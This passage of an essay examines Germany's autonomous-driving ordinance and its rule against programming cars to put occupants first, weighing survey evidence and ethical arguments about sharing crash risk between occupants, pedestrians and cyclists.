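The KBA can still look for occupant priority in other ways. Under the ordinance, each requirement relevant to the operating area must at least be simulated, with three or more combinations of parameters, so the process should include a simulated dilemma. After approval, the KBA can demand access to the manufacturer's software and algorithms. This check would be more reliable, because an engineer could find an explicit preference for occupants in the code, although a preference learned from driving data would be harder to find.

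The memorandum also allows a transitional period in which the manufacturer's own declaration is enough for technical requirements that nobody can yet test. The ministry did not say whether this applies to the Mercedes rule. If it does, a company could satisfy the authority by declaring that its cars do not put their occupants first.

The KBA must withdraw a manufacturer's approval if its vehicles no longer meet the requirements or if it made false declarations. The draft had also required withdrawal if the KBA could not rule out a "concrete" danger to life or limb. The Bundesrat's committees wanted to delete "concrete" so that the KBA could act before a specific person was in danger.

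A carmaker cannot easily avoid the rule by seeking approval elsewhere in Europe. Germany accepts another member state's approval only if that state applied an equivalent standard, including the requirements of the annex. The European Commission also included a matching clause in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which it issued in August 2022 for the approval of fully automated vehicles. The clause forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of the people inside.

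### Private cars and what Mercedes sells

The ministry expected 80 new operating areas a year, each with four vehicles, and about 400 areas after five years. In February 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom reported that the move from testing to regular operation had stalled in Germany while other countries were advancing much faster. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom called the 2022 ordinance a milestone and asked politicians to build on it and make it more practical. Bitkom speaks for companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but its account of the delay fits how demanding the procedure is.

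Private owners face the greatest obstacles. Under the ministry's draft, the keeper of a Level 4 car must obtain approval for its operating area, for which the ministry calculated fees of up to 79,060 euros. The keeper must also provide a "technical supervisor", who has an engineering or technician's qualification and can switch off the autonomous function or approve a manoeuvre from a control room. The car must undergo a check with a short test drive before each journey, a full inspection every 90 days and an official roadworthiness test every six months. The ministry assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such cars in the foreseeable future.

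It expected most of the early demand to come from public transport. *Die Zukunft fährt autonom* (Bundesregierung, 2024), the national strategy for autonomous driving, likewise names public transport and freight as the promising uses. The first people affected by the Mercedes rule are therefore likely to be bus passengers, who did not buy the vehicle or choose its software. A driverless lorry may have no occupants for the rule to put first.

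The rule does not apply to the Mercedes products closest to von Hugo's subject. Drive Pilot, which the company put on sale in Germany in 2022, is a Level 3 system for motorways. The system von Hugo demonstrated to Baldwin in San Francisco in 2026 is driver assistance, so the person at the wheel remains responsible for the driving. Mercedes does have a Level 4 approval, which the KBA granted in 2022 for a parking system it developed with Bosch. The car parks itself in a garage at Stuttgart airport after everyone has got out, so it has no occupants to prioritize.

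Mercedes has described how it turns law and ethics into technical requirements, but not how it would resolve von Hugo's dilemma. In Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress* (2021), Christoph Höhmann, an engineer in the legal department, explained that lawyers and developers had gone through every traffic regulation and worked out how a machine could follow it. The result was an internal set of legal, ethical and safety requirements, the Daimler Automated Driving Requirements. The article contains no rule on occupants and people outside the car.

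Höhmann also said that Mercedes measures its automated systems against "model drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. If another vehicle swerves in so close that a collision is almost impossible to avoid, for example, he said the developers must first determine how model drivers would handle it. This benchmark is sensible for judging reaction times and braking, but less useful for deciding whom to protect, because the manufacturer cannot claim the excuse available to a driver who saves himself.

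## Is there a good case for protecting occupants first?

There is a good case for protecting the occupants in many crashes, but not for programming a car to put them first every time. Von Hugo's argument about certainty favors protecting the pedestrian in some crashes. The commercial argument is stronger than it sounds, because people who refuse to buy a safer car go on driving a more dangerous one. A manufacturer's duty to its customers and the rarity of dilemmas are weaker reasons for putting occupants first.

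### Saving the person you can be sure of

Von Hugo wanted to save the people in the car because those are the ones you know you can save. A car has more information about its occupants than about anyone else. It can detect that they are wearing seat belts, and its engineers have crash-tested the body around them. It can estimate roughly where a pedestrian is and how fast she is walking, but it can't predict whether she will jump back or whether swerving at speed will cause a spin that hits her anyway. If the car gives up a nearly certain chance to save its occupants for an uncertain chance to save the pedestrian, it may save nobody.

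Whether this justifies occupant priority depends on each person's chances of survival. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane and hit a pedestrian, or swerve into a concrete barrier. The chances of survival below are invented.

| Case | If the car brakes | If the car swerves | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road, one pedestrian | Occupant 95%, pedestrian 10% | Occupant 20%, pedestrian 60% | 1.05 braking, 0.80 swerving |
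| City street, one pedestrian | Occupant 99%, pedestrian 30% | Occupant 90%, pedestrian 95% | 1.29 braking, 1.85 swerving |
| Fast road, two pedestrians | Occupant 95%, each pedestrian 10% | Occupant 20%, each pedestrian 60% | 1.15 braking, 1.40 swerving |

On the fast road with one pedestrian, von Hugo is right, because braking improves the occupant's chance of survival by 75 percentage points, while swerving improves the pedestrian's by only 50. In the city, the occupant is still the person most likely to survive, but his belt and airbag make him nearly as safe if the car swerves into the barrier. Braking there raises his chance by 9 points and lowers the pedestrian's by 65. Von Hugo spoke of preventing the one death you can be sure of preventing, and in the city the pedestrian's death comes much closer to fitting that description. His principle supports the rescue that is more likely to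 work, which will not always be the occupant's.

In the third case, each pedestrian is less likely to be saved than the occupant, but the pedestrians' chances add up to more than the occupant's. That total is the only reason to favor the pedestrians, and the Ethics Commission would object to calculating it and weighing it against the occupant's life.

A defender of von Hugo could answer that the occupant's figures come from crash tests while the pedestrian's are guesses, so a cautious engineer should give the pedestrian's less weight. Somewhat less weight may be sensible, but to favor the occupant in the city case, the engineer would have to cut the pedestrian's gain from 65 points to less than 9. Bonnefon and colleagues raised a similar problem when they asked whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider.

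The public does not seem to give certainty any special weight either. Krügel's doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), summarises three online studies with 1,011 people in the United States. When a runaway trolley would certainly kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one, 92 percent wanted to divert it. When the five had a 1 percent chance of escaping, 91 percent still did. Support fell gradually as the chance of escape rose, and was 49 percent when that chance reached 80 percent. At that point the expected number of deaths is one on either track, so people who weigh the number of victims by their probability of dying would be expected to split about evenly.

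### Would anyone buy the car?

The argument from adoption is that occupant priority could save lives overall by getting people to switch to self-driving cars sooner. Suppose, again with invented figures, that self-driving cars in general use would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in some country, and that occupant priority would kill ten more people a year than an even-handed program. If occupant priority persuaded people to switch one year sooner, the extra deaths would take a century to cancel out the 1,000 lives saved.

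The best-known evidence that buyers care this much comes from the *Science* paper by Bonnefon and colleagues. They recruited 1,928 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, paid them 25 cents each and divided them among six studies.

The first three studies were mainly about morality. The 76 percent who favoured sacrificing the passenger came from the first, in which 182 people weighed one passenger against ten pedestrians. In the second, 451 people considered between one and 100 pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23 percent. That is the closest the experiments came to von Hugo's choice between one life and another, and most people sided with the passenger. In the third, 259 people imagined a passenger beside them, in some cases a relative, and still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale.

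The same 259 people answered differently when the researchers asked what they would buy. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car the participants would buy themselves.

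A rule that binds every manufacturer looks like the obvious answer. Suppose occupant priority lowers each owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million, but adds three in a million to the combined risk of everyone around the car. Each buyer is better off with it, whatever the others choose. But if everyone buys it, the average person's risk rises by two in a million, because other people's cars add more risk than their own car removes. A common rule against occupant priority prevents this, and no carmaker loses customers to a less scrupulous rival.

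The last two studies suggest that this answer is incomplete. Among 376 people, average support for laws enforcing self-sacrifice stayed below the midpoint even if the car would save ten lives. Among another 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Under a common rule, Mercedes would not lose buyers to BMW, but buyers could still keep the cars they already have. The researchers warned that the resulting delay in adoption could lead to more deaths than the rule prevented.

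That warning applies less to the law Germany adopted. The experiments concerned a duty to sacrifice passengers, which the Mercedes rule does not impose, so a buyer who rejects such a duty might still accept the rule. Participants were also saying whether they would buy cars that were not yet on sale, and the researchers did not expect opinions to stay the same. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautioned against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, because they may not reflect how people behave.

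Later experiments support the moral findings more clearly than the commercial ones. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, although the perceived risk of injury affected their choice. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, 2.3 million volunteers were only slightly more likely to spare pedestrians than passengers. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, put the difference at 10 percentage points, compared with 51 points for saving more lives rather than fewer.

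The Moral Machine also forced its users to pick a victim. Paulo and colleagues describe a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who added the option of treating both sides equally. In one version, 61 percent chose equal treatment over favouring the young or the old. Some people who appear to prefer pedestrians or passengers may likewise want the car to favour neither, which is roughly the position of German law.

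Another proposal is to let each owner choose the car's ethics setting. This would satisfy the buyers but bring back the problem that a common rule is meant to solve. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against having any such setting, whether personal or compulsory. But a car without one still has to brake or swerve, and somebody must write the program that decides which.

Even if occupant priority saved lives overall by speeding up adoption, the people it endangered would have grounds to complain. Koopman and Widen argue that reducing total harm is not enough to make a self-driving car acceptably safe, and that its makers must also limit how much risk it shifts onto vulnerable people. The adoption argument therefore supports avoiding rules that frighten buyers for no good purpose, but it only weakly supports letting buyers pass their risks on to pedestrians.

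### What a carmaker owes its customers

A manufacturer might claim a special duty to the people who ride in its cars, like a doctor's duty to her own patients. The claim is stronger for a driverless car than for an ordinary one. Someone at the wheel could swerve to save his own life, and German criminal law might excuse him. In a Level 4 car he has given up that chance, so it seems reasonable to expect the company that controls the steering to act on his behalf.

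Kirchmair replies that neither companies nor private individuals may make life-or-death decisions, except in emergencies such as those where their own lives are at stake, which is never true of Mercedes. He adds that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, so the law has to settle these cases. This is a good argument against letting a company choose for itself, but it does not show that occupant priority is wrong, since a legislature could accept everything Kirchmair says here and still enact occupant priority.

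A more direct objection is that the bystander is not a party to the contract between Mercedes and its customer, so the two cannot agree to put her in danger. A doctor may treat her own patient first, but she may not take a stranger's kidney to treat him. The duty to customers justifies stronger doors and better airbags, and it may justify refusing to drive a customer off a cliff, but it does not justify steering at someone on the pavement.

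Some people in the industry share this view. *All things equal* reports interviews in which 46 experts considered a car that must either hit a fallen boulder, killing its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Eight of them insisted that the occupant should bear the danger, even when the interviewers changed the victims' ages or numbers. One explained that the occupant had chosen the risk of travelling and "the person walking to the side didn't make that decision". Another applied this even to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the risk for them. Few of the experts took a self-interested view, but eight out of 46 is far from a consensus for the opposite one.

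The objection cannot rest on consent alone. A child in the back seat has not agreed to the risk, and a pedestrian who runs across a motorway has helped to create the danger. Katznelson, in *The 21st Century Trolley*, asked whether passengers are not always involved in generating mobility risks, and read Rule 9 as pointing towards "suicidal cars". That reading goes too far, because someone who gets into a car may lose any claim to have its dangers shifted to somebody else, but does not agree to die whenever that would help a stranger. The commission rejected any duty to make that sacrifice.

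### Rare dilemmas and everyday risks

Many engineers agree with von Hugo that the question has received too much attention. Krügel adds two objections from the philosophical literature. One critic argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash. Another points out that a car with enough control to choose its victim could probably avoid the crash.

If dilemmas almost never happen, a company could promise to put occupants first with hardly any added risk to pedestrians. But the promise would then hardly benefit occupants either, except by reassuring them. That dilemmas are rare is a reason not to spend much time on the question, but it does not favour one answer over another.

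It is also true only of the dramatic cases. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the *Science* study, told Prospect in *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that people who dismiss such cases as extremely rare miss the point. A car's speed, its following distance, its position in the lane and how aggressively it overtakes also alter the risks for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) compared the ethics of self-driving cars to the ethics of bull bars, the rigid metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of their cars. A bull bar protects the car and its occupants, especially when they hit a large animal, but it makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one aren't choosing to kill anyone, and after a single crash it may be impossible to say whether the victim would have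 lived without it. Over many thousands of crashes, however, bull bars shift deaths from the people inside the car to the people outside it.

Software can have the same effect. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane could leave the cyclist 2 metres, or move 30 centimetres further from the lorry and leave him 1.7 metres. Both are legal in a German town, where the minimum is 1.5 metres. If moving over lowered the occupant's risk of death from four to two in 100 million and raised the cyclist's from two to five, nobody would notice the difference on one trip. But if ten million cars each did this 1,000 times a year, 200 fewer occupants and 300 more cyclists would die every year.

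Manufacturers have considered this kind of choice. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent under which a car could move away from a large object, such as a truck, even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also allows the opposite policy of giving vulnerable road users more room.

Some safety improvements put nobody at greater risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, with an "ethical" one that aimed to distribute risk fairly and a standard one that ignored risk. Taking risk into account in planning the car's path reduced the risk to all road users. Carmakers can therefore start by making everyone safer, and the argument about protecting occupants first concerns the trade-offs that remain.

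When the risks are small, people seem less selfish than they did in the *Science* experiments. Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and a collision was least likely if the car stayed in the middle. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash so that fewer people would die if one happened. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. Confusion does not explain the result, because 92 percent of participants in a follow-up identified the middle as the safest place for them.

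Still, the survey's risks were imaginary, and people find it easier to be generous with those than with real ones. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported that 4,104 people started the survey, but only those who answered two control questions correctly could finish it. The 1,807 who remained may be more careful thinkers than the average road user. However, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) found the same pattern among almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Participants did not show the conflict between approving of a car and wanting to ride in it in any of those countries. This weakens the commercial case for occupant priority in ordinary driving, where a carmaker would have the most opportunities to apply it.

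The Mercedes rule does not clearly cover these choices, because a car that overtakes a cyclist on a quiet street is not avoiding a crash that threatens its occupants' lives. The matching European clause is worded more broadly, but it appears among the requirements for critical traffic scenarios.

The German ordinance's general duty to weigh risks comes closer, but how much risk it allows is unclear. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), some of the ordinance's provisions assume a complete absence of risk and others only the absence of unreasonable risk. No car could overtake a cyclist under the first standard, but an approval authority applying the second would probably accept both 2 metres and 1.7. A manufacturer whose cars routinely drove closer to cyclists to keep further from lorries might therefore break no rule, provided the cars left cyclists the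 legal minimum distance.
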